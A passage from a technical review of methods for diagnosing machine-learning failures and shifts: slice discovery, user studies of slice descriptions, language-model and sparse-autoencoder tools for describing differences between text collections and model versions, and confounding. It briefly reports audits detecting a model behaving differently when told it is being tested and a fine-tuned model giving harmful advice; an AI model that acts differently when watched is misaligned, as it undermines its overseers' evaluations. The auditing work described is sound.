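| CelebA | Man or woman | Blond men (77%), women with heavy make-up | 97% for other men |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Cats outdoors (56%), dogs indoors (48%) | 93–94% |
| MNIST-Sum | Sum of two handwritten digits | 1 + 1 not coloured red (0%), 2 + 2 (0%) | 93–100% |

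The second CelebA group, women with heavy make-up, may not be a weak group, because they probably resemble women with lipstick. Konforti and colleagues report accuracy on women by lipstick instead of make-up, and it is 98% for those with lipstick and 68% for those without.

The main measure, Precision@10, uses the ten most typical images of each slice. For each known group, it finds the slice with the most images from that group among its ten, then averages these fractions over the groups. If the best slice for land birds on water has nine of them among its ten images, and the best slice for water birds on land has six, Precision@10 is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. The table shows results for models that learned the concepts first and then the labels. GEORGE clusters each class by the model's internal features, and HiBug2 searches combinations of up to three concepts.

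| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE clearly did best on CelebA and MNIST-Sum, but it only matched GEORGE on MetaShift. Its lead over Domino on Waterbirds was about as large as the variation between runs.

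The comparison also favours CB-SLICE in two ways. First, it searches only among errors, where the weak groups are concentrated. In MNIST-Sum, the uncoloured 1 + 1 images are 0.7% of the validation data but, going by the reported accuracies, about 18% of the errors. Konforti and colleagues think this probably explains the advantage. Second, CB-SLICE returned more slices, for example 16 on CelebA compared with two for Domino. Because Precision@10 counts only the best slice for each group, returning more slices gives a method more chances of a good match. A fairer test would run every method on only the errors and have each return the same number of slices.

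The explanations may be more useful to an operator than the scores. In one slice, the model misclassified land birds as water birds because it wrongly predicted that they were medium-sized, and 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. The water background alone couldn't explain these errors, since the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In other slices, the model got every listed concept right but the label wrong, usually because that combination of concepts was rare in the training data. More examples of the combination might help in those cases, but when the model gets a concept wrong, it needs to recognize that concept better.

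These explanations apply only to a concept bottleneck model, which requires concept labels for training. Its failures can also differ from those of an ordinary network. The ordinary network correctly classified 75% of water birds on land, compared with 48% for the concept model in the table. An operator who trained a concept model to diagnose an ordinary one could investigate failures that the ordinary one doesn't have.

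### Asking a person about a few examples

Another option is to ask a person which errors belong together. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on online comments labelled for toxicity. A person first marks a few comments as inside or outside a slice. A program uses these labels to train a classifier on the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model. The person then labels the comment with the least certain prediction, and the process repeats.

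For a slice of comments that readers marked with "disagree", the classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 membership labels (2%). A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels (8%). Slices about women or Christians needed only a few hundred labels, probably because they contain words that make them easy to identify. For "disagree" and "sad", some versions hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

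These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how common each slice is, because always answering "outside" would also be accurate for a rare slice.

The errors also matter if an operator uses such a classifier to track a weak group in new data. Suppose it correctly classifies 85% of inputs both inside and outside the group. If the group grows from 5% to 25% of the data, its measured share rises from 18.5% to 32.5%. Multiplying this 14-point rise by the 40-point accuracy gap predicts that overall accuracy falls by 5.6 points, when it actually falls by 8.

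### Slices that look bad by chance

Slice searches, like SHIFT, check many candidates, so some will look bad by chance. Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% in every group, and an operator checks 1,000 groups using a sample of 50 inputs from each. On average, about 25 of the groups will have an observed error rate of 20% or more.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes an audit called JANUS to filter out such findings. The auditor fixes a list of yes-or-no properties before looking at the errors, and splits the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, JANUS calculates the difference in error rate between examples with and without it. It then creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the discovery examples, so that any remaining link with the errors is due to chance.

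If R of L real properties and D of K decoys show a difference of at least τ, the estimated share of false findings is

(L/K) × D / R

The program picks the smallest τ that keeps this at or below 10%. With ten properties and 200 decoys, six properties can pass if at most 12 decoys do. Each property that passes must then show a difference of at least ten points in the same direction in the holdout set.

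In one audit, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables. It failed on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern and four combinations of long chains with other features. It also confirmed that the error rate was lower when the needed rows came late in the tables. The long-chain pattern and its four combinations are one finding, so the number of confirmed slices can overstate the number of problems.

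On LongBench v2, a test of questions about long texts, the model was wrong 51% of the time. SliceLine found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%, but JANUS confirmed none of the 41 properties it tested. SliceLine's groups could still be real, because they combined several properties and JANUS tested only single ones. In a separate split, examples with many names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower in the discovery set but only 5 points lower in the holdout set, which shows the danger of flukes more directly.

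JANUS doesn't guarantee a limit on false findings. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one false finding in 2.6% to 8.5% of audits. With the same holdout check, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that compares the r-th smallest of L p-values with 0.10 × r/L, did so in 1.4% to 1.6%. The two methods gave identical results on the real audits, so an operator may do just as well with the standard correction if they keep the holdout check.

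The small samples and strict rules make real problems easy to miss. With 115 to 160 examples, JANUS confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. A difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it about 80% of the time, so an audit that confirms nothing is little evidence that a model has no weak groups.

A search can also exaggerate a real weakness. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returns only the misclassified photographs makes the model's accuracy on this group look like 0%. CB-SLICE has this problem because its slices contain only errors. To estimate how much accuracy would fall if the group grew, an operator needs a fresh sample that also includes the group's correctly classified members.

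### Failures that nobody planted

A benchmark can score a method only on groups someone has already labelled, but the main reason to cluster by content is to find groups nobody thought of. A slice that matches no known group could be a real discovery or noise. Konforti and colleagues found one such slice, in which the model classified a 3 on the right as a 2, but they could judge it only by looking at examples. Plumb and colleagues could count false slices on synthetic images, where they knew every weak group, but not on photographs.

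Planted failures may also differ from natural ones. Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether mislabelling the training data creates the same kind of weakness that arises naturally. In 25 of their 90 photograph experiments, the model didn't learn all the intended failures. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that most benchmarks have one label per image and a simple misleading attribute. They don't cover models that locate or outline objects, whose errors can depend on how several objects are arranged.

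Benchmarks that plant only one weak group also make repair look safer than it is. Plumb and colleagues cite evidence that fixing one weakness often makes others worse, so an operator who finds and fixes only one of three weak groups could harm the other two.

They suggest a test that needs no known groups. People look at the slices and describe where the model fails, and researchers then measure the model's accuracy on new images that fit the description. A description such as "zebras outside" would pass only if the model did worse on new photographs of zebras outside.

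## Whether people draw correct conclusions from the groups they are shown

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested descriptions of this kind with 15 computer science students. They give an example of how a wrong description can waste effort. A company is testing an object detector for self-driving cars, and someone concludes from a slice that it misses stop signs in snow. The company might then collect more photographs in snowy regions or delay the launch there, even though the detector does just as well in snow.

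### Sixty slices and 180 descriptions

Johnson and colleagues studied a model that detects objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They planted no failures in the model. They chose five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and, for each, used only photographs that contain it, so every error was a missed object. For each kind, they took the top four slices from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot, two methods that cluster images by content and errors, as well as four random samples of the model's errors.

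Each student saw 12 slices, four from each method, without knowing which method produced them. For each slice, the screen showed 20 photographs, with errors outlined in red, and the model's accuracy on those 20 and on all photographs of the object. The student described one group on which the model seemed to fail, marked the photographs that matched the description, and rated how difficult the slice was to describe. Three students described each slice.

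A description counted as correct if

accuracy for the object − accuracy on images that fit the description ≥ 0.20

Johnson and colleagues searched for images that fit each description by ranking the photographs with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. They looked through the 80 best matches and kept up to 40 that fit. They found fewer than 15 for 44 of the 180 descriptions, so they could check only the other 136. The results therefore reveal little about descriptions of rare groups.

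| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions, main measure | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Correct when compared with all photographs of the object | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Correct with a different image search | 89% | 67% | 48% |
| Matching pictures out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

By the main measure, only Domino was significantly better than random errors (p = 0.0007). PlaneSpot also did better than random errors, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The Domino result is probably less certain than its p-value implies, because the test treats all descriptions as independent, although three students described each slice and each method supplied only 20 slices.

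The ranking of the methods stayed the same in all three versions, but the percentages varied a lot. The main version measures accuracy for an object on the 100 images that best match a phrase such as "a photo of broccoli", which are mostly easy pictures. The model detected broccoli in 88% of these images, but in only 58% of all photographs that contain it. A group with 65% accuracy would therefore count as a weakness, although the model does better on it than on broccoli in general.

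This choice by Johnson and colleagues is reasonable because the images CLIP finds for a description are probably easier than average too. Comparing them with all photographs of the object, as in the second row, may therefore be too strict. The search in the third row looks for images that match the description better than they match the object's name. It finds more images that fit the description, but they tend to be harder. Depending on the version, between 11% and 47% of the descriptions of Domino's slices were wrong, so an operator should check a description before acting on it.

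### Why a consistent slice can mislead

It is natural to trust a slice more when its pictures clearly have something in common, and researchers have relied on this too. Johnson and colleagues point out that d'Eon and colleagues argued for their own method partly because the pictures within a competing method's slices seemed to have little in common.

In the study, though, the number of matching pictures did not predict whether a description was correct (correlation 0.06). Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. The students found PlaneSpot's slices significantly easier to describe than random errors, but their descriptions weren't significantly more accurate.

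Suppose a model detects stop signs in 80% of all photographs and in 80% of the 200 photographs taken in snow, so it misses 40 signs in snow. A program returns a slice of 20 snowy photographs, 15 of which are errors. All 20 fit the description "stop signs in snow", and the model's accuracy on them is 25%, but the model does no worse in snow than it does overall. Twenty snowy photographs picked at random would contain about four errors.

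Slice discovery programs favour such slices by design. PlaneSpot ranks slices by error rate times number of errors, so the misleading slice would score 0.75 × 15 = 11.25, while all 200 snowy photographs together would score only 0.20 × 40 = 8. Johnson and colleagues likewise suspect that methods built to return many errors return an unrepresentative sample of each group.

The 15 errors might still have a narrower cause, such as snow stuck to the signs. The slice would then contain a real weakness, but "snow" would describe it too broadly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires a slice to have a higher average error than the data as a whole and to be as coherent as possible. A slice can meet both conditions and still mislead people, because the words they choose to describe it may also apply to many images outside it.

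The remedy is to check the description on images the program did not select. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that tries to find every example fitting a given description. In the snow example, it would ideally return all 200 photographs, and the operator would see that accuracy is 80%.

A random sample can be enough to tell whether a model is less accurate in snow. Among 50 snowy photographs, a model with 80% accuracy overall would miss about 10 signs if snow made no difference, and about 20 if its accuracy in snow were 60%. With only 15 photographs, the minimum in the study, it would miss six or more signs about 6% of the time even if snow made no difference, which would look like a drop of at least 20 points.

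A slice can also be too mixed for any description to fit. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) reports that Domino's top slice contained 64% of all the cases one vision model missed. A single concept is unlikely to explain so many errors, so Domino's good results on COCO may not carry over to other models and data.

### Different people, different descriptions

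All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, including one that they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different.

Two annotators judged which descriptions were equivalent, and Johnson and colleagues counted a match if either annotator saw one. The annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 matching pairs, so if both had been required to see a match, there would have been even less agreement between descriptions.

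Some of the disagreement probably arose because the instructions required each student to name a single group. In a pilot study without this rule, people often named two, such as giraffes in silhouette and giraffes with a striped animal. Two students who described the same slice differently could therefore both be right. An operator could ask several colleagues to describe a slice and then check each description separately.

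The students knew some machine learning but had no special knowledge of the pictures, which were everyday photographs that required almost none. Radiologists looking at X-rays might notice more, or they might read familiar explanations into a slice. The students also described a model's errors in one dataset rather than a change between two, and they did not have to decide whether to retrain a model or delay a launch. The study therefore tests only an early step of what an operator must do after an alarm.

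### Later studies of slice tools

Several later user studies mainly recorded what people thought of a tool. In *AttributionScanner* (2024), machine learning experts said the tool helped them validate models and that they were confident in their insights. For *VISLIX* (2025), six outside experts took a ten-minute tutorial, thought aloud while using the tool for half an hour, and filled in a questionnaire. Such studies can show whether people find a tool pleasant and understandable. But the students in Johnson and colleagues' study also found PlaneSpot's slices easy to describe, and about half of their descriptions were wrong.

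In *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners compared the tool with its predecessor and chose which they preferred on each of four criteria. One criterion, insight, was partly about whether the slices matched the failures they expected, which favours slices that confirm what people already believe.

In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) observed 13 data scientists working with a survey of 129,880 airline passengers in one-hour sessions. In one task, the participants looked for subgroups in which a model often wrongly predicted whether a passenger was satisfied. The model's overall error rate was 4.8%. Eight participants identified passengers outside the airline's loyalty programme, and seven identified passengers who had given several neutral ratings.

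Divisi largely avoids the problem in the snow example because it defines subgroups by rules on recorded features. A rule such as "not in the loyalty programme" covers everyone who fits it, including those for whom the model was right. Users can also change a rule and immediately see the new figures. One participant was surprised that flight delays hardly appeared among the causes of dissatisfaction, so they made a rule for long delays and compared it with the other rules. A participant in Johnson and colleagues' study had wanted a similar way to check how good a description was.

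Editing a rule can also show which of its conditions matters. In an example from Sivaraman and colleagues, when a request to a language model contained words about both law enforcement and laws, both recorded responses were unsafe 84% of the time. The figure was 80% with only the law enforcement condition and 52% with only the laws condition, so the law enforcement condition accounts for most of the pattern.

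Five of the 13 participants wondered whether some patterns were due to chance or to correlated features, which they couldn't determine from Divisi. If most passengers outside the loyalty programme flew economy, for instance, a rule about membership might reflect ticket type instead. Sivaraman and colleagues analysed what the participants said and did, but did not score the findings as right or wrong or compare the tool with another way of working. The study is good evidence that people can use such a tool to explore and question subgroups, but not that they reach more accurate conclusions with it.

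### Experts with a visual drift tool

*Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to an operator's actual task. Its tool, DriftVis, shows on a scatterplot how new data differ from a model's training data. An expert can select some of the new points, train a small additional model on them and combine it with the existing models.

They designed it after two months of weekly discussions with four experts, one of whom is a co-author. The experts wanted to know where a shift had occurred so that they could label less new data, and why it had happened so that they could choose the right response. One had seen a model get worse because someone had moved a camera, which called for no change to the model.

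In the first case study, a researcher from the China Meteorological Administration used the tool to update a model that predicts rain at a US air base. The original model was trained only on data from the summer of 1949. The first shifts she found were the arrival of autumn and winter, which a meteorologist could have predicted without the tool. She later noticed a less obvious change, some unusually hot days with low air pressure, and updated the model for those too.

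From June 1953 to May 1954, the version she had last updated in September 1952 was right on 81% of days, compared with 74% for a version from June 1950. This is weak evidence for the tool, because the newer version had also learned from more recent data. Yang and colleagues did not compare it with a model simply retrained every few months.

In the second case study, a machine learning researcher updated a model that sorts conference papers by topic. Its accuracy on papers from 2012 to 2015 rose from 58% to 74%. The study again included no comparison with automatic retraining. The researcher had also expected the shift, because he knew that deep learning had become popular in those years, so we can't tell whether the tool would have helped someone who didn't know the cause.

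The tool's drift score measures the distance between new data and the training data, so adding new data to the training set will usually lower the score even if the predictions don't improve. Yang and colleagues also take a fall in this score after an update as a sign of success, but the accuracy figures are much better evidence.

### Explanations without user tests

Practitioners want help after an alarm. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists finding the root cause of a problem among the most frequently reported challenges. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites a survey of 188 practitioners who wanted suggestions for improvement and meaningful alerts that don't overload them. But *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), another review, finds that researchers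 have paid comparatively little attention to whether people can understand alerts and act on them.

Researchers who work on shift explanations admit this gap. Hinder and colleagues call much of the work very basic and say future methods will need user studies. Kulinski and Inouye did not test their transport maps on users. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) proposes a monitor based on experts' knowledge of likely causes, but leaves the question of whether engineers consider it helpful to future surveys and interviews.

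Babbar and colleagues say that there is no standard way to evaluate explanations of the difference between two datasets, and no guarantee that anyone can act on them. In one of their examples, they built two sets of mammograms that differed in breast density, had a program pick four typical images from each, and concluded from these images that density was the main difference. Since they already knew the answer, this doesn't show that a radiologist who didn't know it would have reached the same conclusion. They suggest building benchmark datasets with known differences, which would make it possible to test this.

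Another way to evaluate a diagnosis is to measure whether it leads to a better response. *What Changed?* (2026) does this for automated responses. After each alarm, a program identifies the type of shift, then retrains the model if the outcomes have shifted and keeps it if only the inputs have (covariate shift). In one simulation of outcome shift, accuracy was 60.4% without retraining and 86.2% with it, and the program did as well as always retraining. Under covariate shift, always retraining used 2,000 new labels to raise accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%, while the program used none. People might follow the diagnosis less consistently, so a similar experiment with human operators would have to record their decisions as well as whether they understood the shift.

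## Describing the difference between two text collections in words

A language model can look at examples and describe what they have in common, as Johnson and colleagues asked their students to do. It can misread the examples too, so the usual method adds a check. Suppose an online shop has 1,000 customer messages from last year and 1,000 from this month. A language model reads a few messages from each collection and proposes statements such as "complains about delivery". A second model then judges whether each statement is true of each message. If it answers "yes" to one statement for 14% of the old messages and 22% of the new ones, the gap of 8 percentage points is more than four standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance.

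### From GPT-3 to current models

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built an early version with GPT-3, a language model whose prompt had room for only five texts from each collection. Because five random texts may not show the difference, they trained a domain classifier and drew many of the examples from the texts it assigned most confidently to one collection or the other. From 30 such prompts, GPT-3 proposed 60 statements.

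A second model, UnifiedQA, then checked each statement on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection. It answered whether the statement fitted the first text better than the second. The score for a pair was

h = ½ (V(x₁, x₀) − V(x₀, x₁) + 1)

where V is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". They asked in both orders because a model that always answers "yes" then scores ½, the same as guessing.

They tested this on 54 pairs of collections whose difference people had already described. Without the check, a small version of GPT-3 gave a description similar to the human one among its five answers for 7% of the pairs. The check raised this to 31%, training GPT-3 for the task raised it to 61%, and a larger version reached 76%. One description also showed that SUBJ, a dataset researchers had been using to test whether models recognize subjective language, actually contrasts movie reviews with plot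 summaries.

In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the user also states a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. The program again starts with 60 statements and drops any with a p-value above 0.001. Stating the goal made the program correct 12% more often on 300 synthetic problems, each of which had a second, distracting difference. On real problems, stating the goal made the program produce relevant statements 31% more often.

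Later studies replaced GPT-3, UnifiedQA and the 2023 program's checker, Flan-T5, with general-purpose models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. These models need no special training for the task and accept much longer prompts. Newer models have since outperformed them, so an operator could probably get better results today than those reported below.

### Counting features in every text

A model that reads only a sample may miss a difference that appears in the other texts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in December 2025, instead search all the texts for thousands of concepts at once. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder converts this list into feature activations, a, from which it can approximately rebuild x:

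a = σ(Wx + b) and x ≈ W′a + b′

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the other values. Training also pushes most feature activations to zero, so only a few features describe each token, and each feature tends to respond to one concept, such as late parcels or sarcasm. Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B. The texts can come from any person or model, because Llama only processes them.

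The comparison has five steps:

1. For each text, record each feature's highest activation on any token.
2. For each feature, calculate the share of texts in each collection in which it is active at least once.
3. Keep the 200 features with the largest differences, ignoring any below 3 percentage points.
4. Give Gemini 2.5 Flash ten texts with the feature and ten without it, and have it write a label.
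5. Have Gemini combine the labels into at most ten statements, then judge each statement on every text.

In the shop's messages, a feature for late parcels might be active in 140 old messages and 220 new ones, which would easily pass the third step.

Jiang and colleagues first tried to recover known differences. They compared film descriptions from one genre with those from others, and chatbot answers with versions rewritten in 13 tones. GPT-5 scored each result as 1 for the right difference, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The features averaged 0.75 on films and 0.80 on tones. As a baseline, GPT-5 read both collections and described the main difference in a sentence. This baseline scored 0.90 on films and 0.78 on tones.

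The autoencoder did clearly worse than the baseline on films and about equally well on tones. Its test may have been easier, because GPT-5 compared its top five features with the right answer, but only one sentence from the baseline. However, GPT-5 also wrote the baseline's sentences, which may have biased its scoring in the baseline's favor.

The autoencoder's main advantage is that it processes fewer tokens. The table shows how many million tokens each method processed to produce its statements. In both baselines, Gemini lists the differences between responses to the same prompt, then summarizes them in one baseline and clusters them in the other.

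| Comparison | Autoencoder | Gemini, summarized | Gemini, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three chatbots, each against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| A fine-tuned model against its original | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One model with and without a note about testing or deployment | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The token saving is largest in the first row because Llama processes each response only once, while the baselines reprocess the responses for every comparison. The totals combine tokens from models with different prices, so the saving in money could be larger or smaller.

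The chatbot comparison found that Grok-4 often asks for more context. When a riddle about a carton of eggs ended by asking how many had left the basket, Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket. Its rate of such requests was 46 points higher than that of GPT-5, the next highest. Grok-4 also offered further help more often, again by 46 points, but the clustering baseline found that too. On average, the autoencoder's statements described larger differences than the baselines' did. Together, its ten statements covered more of what was distinctive about a chatbot than the baselines' did when many chatbots were compared, but not when there were only two.

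Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, then improved the clustering baseline and found that it did about as well as the autoencoder. (The two papers share an author.) The autoencoder's statements were more literal. Both methods detected that a newer Gemini version used more tables, but the autoencoder's statement described this as more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. An operator with two collections and a moderate budget may therefore not need an autoencoder.

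### Testing statements on new prompts

Suppose 10% of the messages in both of the shop's collections mention refunds. A model that reads 20 messages from each might find five that mention refunds in one sample and none in the other. A test on those 40 messages gives "mentions refunds" a one-sided p-value of 0.02. But the model proposed the statement because these samples differed in this way, so testing it on the same messages is circular, and the difference would disappear on new ones.

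Jiang and colleagues test their statements on all the responses, including the ones used to generate the statements. The 2023 program also tests statements on the half of the data it draws examples from, but Zhong and colleagues kept the other half so that people could check some of the findings. With about 17,000 texts per collection, the bias from reusing examples was probably small, but it can be serious for an operator with only a few hundred texts.

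Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, strictly separate writing hypotheses from testing them. They give a language model and a modified version of it the same prompts, sort the prompts by topic, and split each topic's prompts in two. GPT-5 reads 20 responses from each version in the first half and writes one hypothesis about how they differ. A judge, Qwen3, then reads responses from the second half without being told which version wrote them, and uses the hypothesis to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each is to come from the original. All responses to one prompt stay in the same half because they resemble each other, and splitting them would carry chance patterns from the first half into the test.

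An AUC of 0.5 means that the judge's ratings don't distinguish the two versions. With N ratings, half for each version, the standard error under guessing is about 1/√(3N). For 400 ratings that is 0.03, so even an AUC of 0.59 is three standard errors above guessing. Pope and colleagues use a rank test with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

They first planted differences by instructing one version to answer as, for example, a believer in Hinduism. In every run, at least one hypothesis named the planted trait. This criterion is lenient because each run had up to 35 hypotheses. If the model that checked for matches wrongly accepted 5% of hypotheses, a run with 35 would have an 83% chance of at least one false match. Prompts on 65% of the other topics revealed the trait, which is more informative.

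They then examined three real modifications. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Modification | Personality and values (135 tested) | Sentence completion (50 tested) | Common misconceptions (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

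The most useful finding is in the second row. One of the ten edits made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the answer to a question about where someone had lived. The edited model's completions then tended to turn to politics involving Albania and the Soviet Union, even when the sentences were about entertainers. A standard test with yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change. Testing all 200 hypotheses for one modification costs roughly $18, or about $0.09 each.

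A hypothesis can pass even if part of it is wrong, because many hypotheses list several differences and the judge may need only one to recognize the version. Zhong and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by cutting off each of GPT-3's statements at the first comma or full stop. An operator could also split a long hypothesis and test each part separately.

### Unreliable judges

Random mistakes by the judge make differences look smaller, as they do when a classifier tracks the size of a weak group. If the judge labels 80% of messages correctly, the shop's 8-point gap shrinks to 4.8 points. More messages would make up for the lost sensitivity, but they wouldn't correct the bias if the judge tended to label longer messages as complaints and this month's messages were longer.

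Changing the judge can change the findings considerably. When Pope and colleagues replaced Qwen3 as the judge, the average number of hypotheses that passed for the edited model fell from 29 to 14 with a Gemini model and to 17 with a small version of GPT-5. All three judges agreed on which modification had changed the model most, so an operator can trust a ranking of large and small changes more than any single borderline finding.

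Kempf and colleagues randomly swap the order of the two responses so that any preference the judge has for the first one cancels out on average. Comparing the judge with people also helps, but people disagree with each other too. When Pope and colleagues checked whether hypotheses matched the planted traits, the model agreed with one human rater in 83% of cases and with another in 77%, and the two raters agreed with each other in 77%.

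### True but trivial differences

Jiang and colleagues found that a model more often used the word "The" to introduce a problem when they told it that it was being evaluated. Another of their validated findings concerned punctuation at the ends of sentences. These findings may be true, but they would not help an operator decide anything.

Ranking statements by the size of the difference can make this worse. Kempf and colleagues separate a statement's frequency (how often the behaviour appears in either response) from its accuracy (how often it then identifies the right model). A difference in rates combines the two:

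difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

One study compared a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice with the original model. The statement that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, for a difference of 0.03. The statement that its responses were shorter had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%, for a difference of 0.73. Ranking the statements by difference would therefore put shorter responses far above harmful advice.

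Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate how interesting each statement would be if true. Harmful advice scored 2.7 out of 5, and brevity scored 1.7. An operator might not agree with these ratings. Zhong and colleagues' 2023 program addresses relevance more directly, because the operator decides what is relevant by stating a goal before the search begins.

### Differences that are never proposed

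Checking statements to reject the false ones doesn't recover any that a method missed. Kempf and colleagues also studied a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, and neither method discovered this. The assumption almost never showed in the responses because few of the 1,000 prompts were relevant to it. The Harry Potter results also depended on the prompts. Questions about personality revealed nothing, while sentence completions revealed vaguer and less accurate answers.

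Rarity causes the same problem in image collections. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) adapted VisDiff, a 2024 propose-and-check method for images, to road scenes. They cropped each pedestrian or vehicle into its own image to avoid mixing many objects from one street scene. A model proposes differences from three random draws of 20 images per collection, and a second network scores how well each description fits every image. The top description scored 0.73 on web images but only 0.56 on real driving images sorted using human annotations, with half credit for partial matches.

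The scores held steady until about half of the images in both collections were irrelevant, then fell quickly. In one driving dataset, 42 of 784,444 vehicles are ambulances. A random sample of 60 images from it would have about a 0.3% chance of including an ambulance, so the model would almost never propose "ambulances".

Skipping the check can produce descriptions of differences that don't exist. Truetsch and colleagues also used a single model to generate descriptions of the differences directly from 100 images per collection. After they shuffled the two collections together so that no difference remained, the model still output the original difference 35% of the time.

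Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, reverses the order of proposing and testing by first testing about 10,000 autoencoder features and then having a language model describe only those that pass. Carlson then checks the descriptions on held-out texts. Because there are so many tests, the procedure limits the probability of k or more false findings, where the researcher chooses k. *Position* (2025) similarly argues that sparse autoencoders are best suited to discovering concepts nobody had thought of.

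This still can't reveal a concept for which the autoencoder has no feature. About 4,000 of the features in Jiang and colleagues' autoencoder had no description, possibly because its maker, Goodfire, had removed many features related to harmful content. An operator looking for new kinds of abuse in customer messages could therefore miss them.

### Associations that look like causes

Delivery complaints could rise from 14% to 22% of the shop's messages even if deliveries got no worse. This would happen if, in both periods, 30% of messages from rural customers and 10% from urban customers were delivery complaints, and the rural share of messages grew from 20% to 60%. The statement "more messages complain about delivery" would be true, but an operator would be wrong to conclude from it that the courier had got worse.

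*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives a similar example from politics. Talk of national parks helps predict a politician's party, but mainly because some states have more public land than others. To correct for this, the method compares texts within groups that the researcher names. It subtracts each group's average from the feature values and from the labels that mark the two collections, then looks for features that still predict the labels. In the shop's data, the feature for delivery complaints would no longer predict them.

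Xu and colleagues also give rare groups more weight. In synthetic tests where the relevant topics were scarce in one collection, the statements this produced scored 0.73 for similarity to the right answers, versus 0.39 with the ordinary method. If complaints rise in one group and fall in another, the changes can cancel out, so they offer a second method that estimates a separate effect for each group. Neither method can adjust for unrecorded causes.

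Carlson points out that a difference can be interpreted causally if people were randomly assigned to the groups. If an experiment shows a piece of information to randomly chosen participants, a concept that appears more often in their answers is an effect of that information. Pope and colleagues' comparison has a similar advantage, because both versions of the model receive the same prompts. The shop could randomly assign this month's orders to its old courier or a new one and compare the messages that follow.

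## Tracing a customer-churn alert to its cause and choosing a response

Few operators can run an experiment like the shop's, so most must work out the cause of a shift from existing records. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a hypothetical case about churn, meaning customers who leave, in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies on model monitoring. The case shows how an investigation could go, but it is not evidence that such investigations succeed.

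A company's model predicts which users are likely to leave, and the company sends offers to those at high risk. One week the number of offers rises by 22%, and the marketing team can't explain why. The machine learning team then checks three things:

1. **The model.** Outcomes arrive a month late, so the team can't measure accuracy. The logs show a successful retraining four days earlier, so the model is probably up to date. But average user activity has dropped, and the model treats inactive users as likely to leave.
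2. **Outside causes.** Age influences activity, but users' ages haven't changed. There was no public holiday. A competitor's campaign would mainly affect certain groups, such as young adults, but activity has fallen in all of them.
3. **The data pipeline.** Records of how the company computes each feature lead from user activity back to a table of sessions. A chat message, forwarded by a bot, mentions that a new release of the logging software stores session length in a new field. The release leaves the old field empty in about 35% of events, and the program that computes activity drops every session without a length.

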